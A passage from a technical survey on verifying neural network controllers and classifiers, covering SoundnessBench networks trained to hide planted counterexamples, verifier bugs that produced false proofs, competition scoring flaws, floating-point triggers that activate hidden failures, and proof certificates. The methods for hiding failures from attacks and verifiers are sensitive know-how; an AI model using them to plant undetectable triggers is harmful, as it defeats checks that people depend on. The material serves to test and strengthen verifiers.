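The violations after the first stage are real violations of the condition on V, but they don't show that any run failed to reach the target. In the earlier system, for example, the state s halves at each step. Suppose V(s) is |s|, except for a small bump that makes V(0.4) = 0.9. On a run from 0.8, V rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in the first step. This violates the condition, so V can't prove that the controller works, but the controller still brings the state through 0.2 and 0.1 towards 0.

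Something similar may have happened with the hardest system, a full quadrotor with 12 state variables. Li and colleagues sampled more than a million runs from the claimed region, and all reached the target. By the 3/n rule, at most about 3 in a million runs fail under the same sampling. But even after long retraining, a longer gradient search with more restarts often still found states where V doesn't fall, so the condition is false in part of the region. The evidence that the controller itself works is strong, but only statistical.

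A next test could start a run from every violation the gradient search finds. If one of these runs never reached the target, it would be a confirmed failure of the closed loop, like Bak and Tran's replayed aircraft collisions. If every run reached the target, a different V might still provide a proof for the same controller.

Violations can also remain after a gradient search stops finding them. Li and colleagues note that small ones may remain at the edges of the region after retraining. While their verifier runs, it searches the pieces with the worst bounds for violations and shrinks the region to exclude any it finds. Pieces it has already proved remain proved because the region only gets smaller. The final proof is sound, but it covers a slightly smaller region than the one targeted in training.

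The time these proofs take rises steeply with the number of state variables. Proofs for systems with two variables took about 4 seconds each, while the proof for CartPole, which has four, took about 21 hours. For the three systems with six variables, the gradient search found no violation in the finished controllers, but a full proof was infeasible.

On the simplified quadrotor, the verifier could still prove a weaker property. It checked only a thin shell around the region where V is at most 0.2 and proved that V falls in that shell. A run that starts inside the region would have to cross the shell to get out, so it can never leave. The proof took about 58 hours and doesn't show that runs reach the target, but it may be enough for a safety property if the region contains no forbidden state.

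## Planted failures: what attacks miss and what verifiers miss

When a gradient search finds nothing and the verifier times out, nobody knows whether the controller is safe. Even a proof can be wrong, because verifiers are complicated programs and may contain bugs. Experimenters can count such mistakes only if they know the right answer in advance, for example by training a network with a built-in failure. If a search finds no counterexample in that network, it has missed one, and if a verifier returns a proof of safety, the proof is wrong.

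### Training a network to hide a failure

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of such networks. They are classifiers that score two classes and pick the one with the higher score, much as an ACAS Xu network picks among five advisories. Each problem has an example input with a known class and a box around it, in which every input value may differ from the example by up to 0.2 or 0.5. The property requires the network to pick the right class everywhere in the box. The network picks the wrong class at the planted counterexample, a point near one corner of the box.

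The network must be wrong at this point and right wherever an attack is likely to look. (An attack is a search, usually guided by gradients, for an input that a classifier gets wrong.) Training therefore minimises the sum of two losses:

- The first loss penalises the network until the wrong class leads by 0.01 at the planted point, and then drops to zero. An ordinary loss would keep increasing the lead, which makes the counterexample easier to find.
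- The second loss comes from adversarial training. In each round, projected gradient descent looks for inputs in the box that the network gets wrong, and training corrects the network there.

Each round of corrections tended to undo earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the inputs from the latest 300 rounds together. In a separate experiment on one type of network, an average of 5.8 to 10 of every ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden with this method. None stayed hidden when they used only the latest ten rounds, and at most 1.2 in ten did on average when they kept 300 rounds but replaced the first loss with an ordinary one.

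The final collection has 26 networks with ten planted counterexamples each. Some of the networks are fully connected, some are convolutional (they slide small filters over a grid of values), and two are small vision transformers, a more complicated design for images. Zhou and colleagues attacked every box with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They kept a planted counterexample only if no attack found any counterexample in its box, which left 206 of the 260. They also added 260 boxes without a planted failure, so that developers can't assume every problem has one.

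On two of the networks, the measured distance from a planted point to the nearest input that the network classifies correctly averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073. The first network has 25 inputs and boxes of width 1. A cube that extends 0.00026 in every direction from its centre would fill about 10⁻⁸² of such a box. The real unsafe regions may extend further in some directions, but random testing has practically no chance of hitting them.

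The attacks missed the failures in all 206 remaining cases because Zhou and colleagues removed every case in which an attack succeeded, so the misses don't measure how good the attacks are. The 54 removed cases are more informative because they show that a stronger attack can find some failures that training hid from a weaker version, which had at most 150 starts and 150 steps.

The collection also provides no evidence of how often ordinary controllers contain such failures, because its examples and their classes are random and the training deliberately hid the failures. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do this deliberately, though it could still leave a tiny unsafe region by accident.

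### What the verifiers returned

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two ways, splitting either on neurons or on input ranges, and Marabou in its competition versions from 2023 and 2024. The fourth verifier, PyRAT, computes enclosures of the network's outputs. These counts for the planted failures follow from the percentages they published:

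| Verifier | Planted failures | Counterexamples found | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 6 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 10 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 3 to 12 | 29 |
| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 3 to 21 | 0 |

PyRAT and Marabou 2024 don't support the vision transformers, which account for 20 of the planted failures. Marabou's results are ranges because the published averages fit more than one count.

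No verifier found more than 21 of the planted counterexamples, although the networks are fairly small. On most problems, the verifiers reached no verdict within the time limit. So even a verifier that is complete in theory can fail in practice to find failures that are hard for attacks to find.

The false proofs are more serious, because a developer might rely on them. All the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both tools compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. In these networks it doesn't, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Because both verifiers used the faulty code, they could confirm each other's false results until the library's developers received the test cases and fixed the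 bug.

Marabou 2023 returned false proofs for 19 of the 20 planted failures in vision transformers and for all ten in one network with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but they have not found the exact cause.

No verifier returned a false proof for a fully connected ReLU network, the type most controllers in earlier sections use. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because these networks contain only 31 of the planted failures and the verifiers reached a verdict on few of them.

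A verifier can also pass the benchmark despite a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT skip a random share of the subproblems at each round of splitting. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when the share reached 38 percent. When they instead shrank the box and the bounds inside the network, producing a false proof took a reduction of at least 26 percent. The planted counterexample lies so close to the corner that a reduction of little more than 2 percent excludes it. The verifiers probably couldn't finish a proof for the smaller box either, and a problem can expose this kind of bug only if the verifier reaches a verdict on it.

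### A perfect score that was unsound

False proofs have also gone unnoticed in the annual verification competition. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that only two tools entered a benchmark of 200 problems on vision transformers. Marabou returned proofs for all 200 problems and α,β-CROWN for 79, so Marabou got the full score.

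The rules deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one. But the organisers didn't know the right answers, so they treated a proof as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. Neither tool produced one on this benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team, which had supplied the problems, had removed any for which it could find a counterexample. This made the benchmark harder but excluded the problems most likely to expose a false proof.

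After the competition, the same team found that Marabou was unsound on these networks. Gurobi could report that no counterexample existed for problems where one was expected. Nobody has established how many of the 200 proofs were false. Without the 100 points it received for this benchmark, Marabou would have come fourth overall instead of second.

By 2025, the competition included problems with known answers. Kaulen and colleagues describe a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample, and the benchmark that turns logical formulas into networks. Of the 100 formula networks, 50 have a counterexample. Three verifiers solved all 100, while SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation, found only 10 of the 50 counterexamples and received 33 penalties. Nobody had trained these networks to evade attacks, so a search can miss many counterexamples even when nobody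 has deliberately hidden them.

### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs can prove something that isn't true of the network in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers analyse a network as a mathematical function with exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds after every operation. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. With 64-bit numbers, the result is 1.

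The order of operations matters too. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then adding 2⁵³ and subtracting 2⁵³, gives 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³, adds the ones and then subtracts 2⁵³, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. In practice, the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs the computer processes at once, and it can change from one run to the next.

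Szász and colleagues used such sums to plant failures in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added neurons that compute a sum and make the network pick wrong classes if the result shows that a particular precision or order of addition was used. The network normally classifies 98.11 percent of test images correctly, but only 0.11 percent when the failure is active.

They tested the triggers that depend on order in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. They also ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images:

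| Trigger | Where the failure was active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| numerical precision | at the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| order of addition, hardest | none of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers include MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver, and β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. They compute their bounds using one particular order of addition. For the easy trigger, these bounds are wide enough to include the result that activates the failure. Four configurations also detected the harder trigger, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck.

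Interval bounds provably cover the deployed network's result if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed system, but there is no such guarantee if any of these differ. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't reveal the harder and hardest triggers, because the networks that contain them behave normally when computed exactly.

With the easy trigger, accuracy using one library on a graphics processor was 98.11 percent in batches of ten and 0.11 percent on single images. This difference matters especially for controllers because they usually receive one input at a time, while testers often process inputs in batches to save time.

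The hardest trigger was inactive in all eight environments, so the network behaves correctly in them. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should detect it anyway, because listing every order of addition a complex system might use is very difficult. This is a good argument if an attacker may have supplied the network, but it is weaker for a controller that developers trained themselves, because the planted sums use numbers as large as 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵), which ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

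Rounding usually changes an ordinary network's output only slightly, so it matters mainly when the output is already very close to the limit. Kaulen and colleagues found such cases in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. When they rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth for violations, penalties for tools other than SobolBox rose from 7 to 58. A developer can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property. For example, if outputs above 1 are forbidden, a proof that the output never exceeds 0.999 leaves room for rounding errors of up to 0.001.

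Szász and colleagues think the best chance of defending against planted triggers is a system that always computes in the same way, with a verifier that reproduces every step. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point and can keep rounding errors within a known limit. They don't provide a verifier that solves the problem. A more recent paper, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), covers certifying networks under the arithmetic that computers actually use.

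### Using tests to check the verifier

A test on the deployed system checks the verifier, the developer's statement of the property, and the computer's arithmetic together. If a proof says that no allowed input violates the property and a test finds a violation, at least one of these is wrong. Testing a controller therefore makes sense even after a successful proof, with the same hardware, precision and batch size as in deployment.

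If a faulty verifier passes a controller with a violation rate of 0.1 percent, a few thousand random tests would probably reveal the mistake, but they would almost certainly miss a failure as small as those in SoundnessBench.

Tests can also help check the verifier by supplying claims known to be false. Suppose a verifier has proved that the one-input controller never exceeds 2. A test at x = 0.7004 gives an output of 1.6, so the claim that the output never exceeds 1.5 is false. If the verifier reports that it has proved this claim too, it has a bug. The check is most demanding when the claimed limit is just below the highest output found in testing. It uses the same network and the same parts of the verifier as the original proof, and takes one extra run. For a harder check, Zhou and colleagues suggest training new networks with planted counterexamples. A developer could build these networks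 with the same kinds of layers as the controller.

### Proofs that another program can check

A user can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but a plain "safe" verdict gives them nothing to check. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving that a mature verifier has no bugs would be close to infeasible. A proof-producing verifier instead records its reasoning in a certificate, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, goes through it step by step, so users only have to trust the checker.

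For the one-input controller and a limit of 2, a certificate could list the four pieces of the input range and show why each is safe. Between 0.7 and 0.7005, the output is 4000·(x − 0.7), so an output above 2 would require x to be above 0.7005, which is outside the piece. The checker confirms each such contradiction and checks that the pieces cover the whole range, so it would detect the gap if the verifier had skipped even one piece. SoundnessBench, by contrast, didn't reveal skipped subproblems until more than a third were missing.

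Marabou can produce tree-shaped certificates, with a branch for each case it checked. The size of the tree depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025), so storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents ways to make certificates smaller and faster to check.

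The checker must be reliable too. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends writing checkers in functional programming languages, which make it possible to prove a checker sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes the first checker for neural network verification with a soundness proof.

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combine Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for logical formulas that also produces proofs. Their verifier writes certificates in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. It also uses the proofs to learn which combinations of neuron states it can rule out, so some of the work of producing proofs also speeds up the search. They report valid certificates in the vast majority of cases and much better performance than existing tools that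 produce comparable proofs.

Only a few verifiers produce certificates so far. Kaulen and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to require one for every "safe" verdict. This would catch bugs like the one in auto_LiRPA, if the checker doesn't rely on the same faulty code. The failures that depend on rounding would still be missed because verifiers assume an ideal mathematical version of the network, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* notes.
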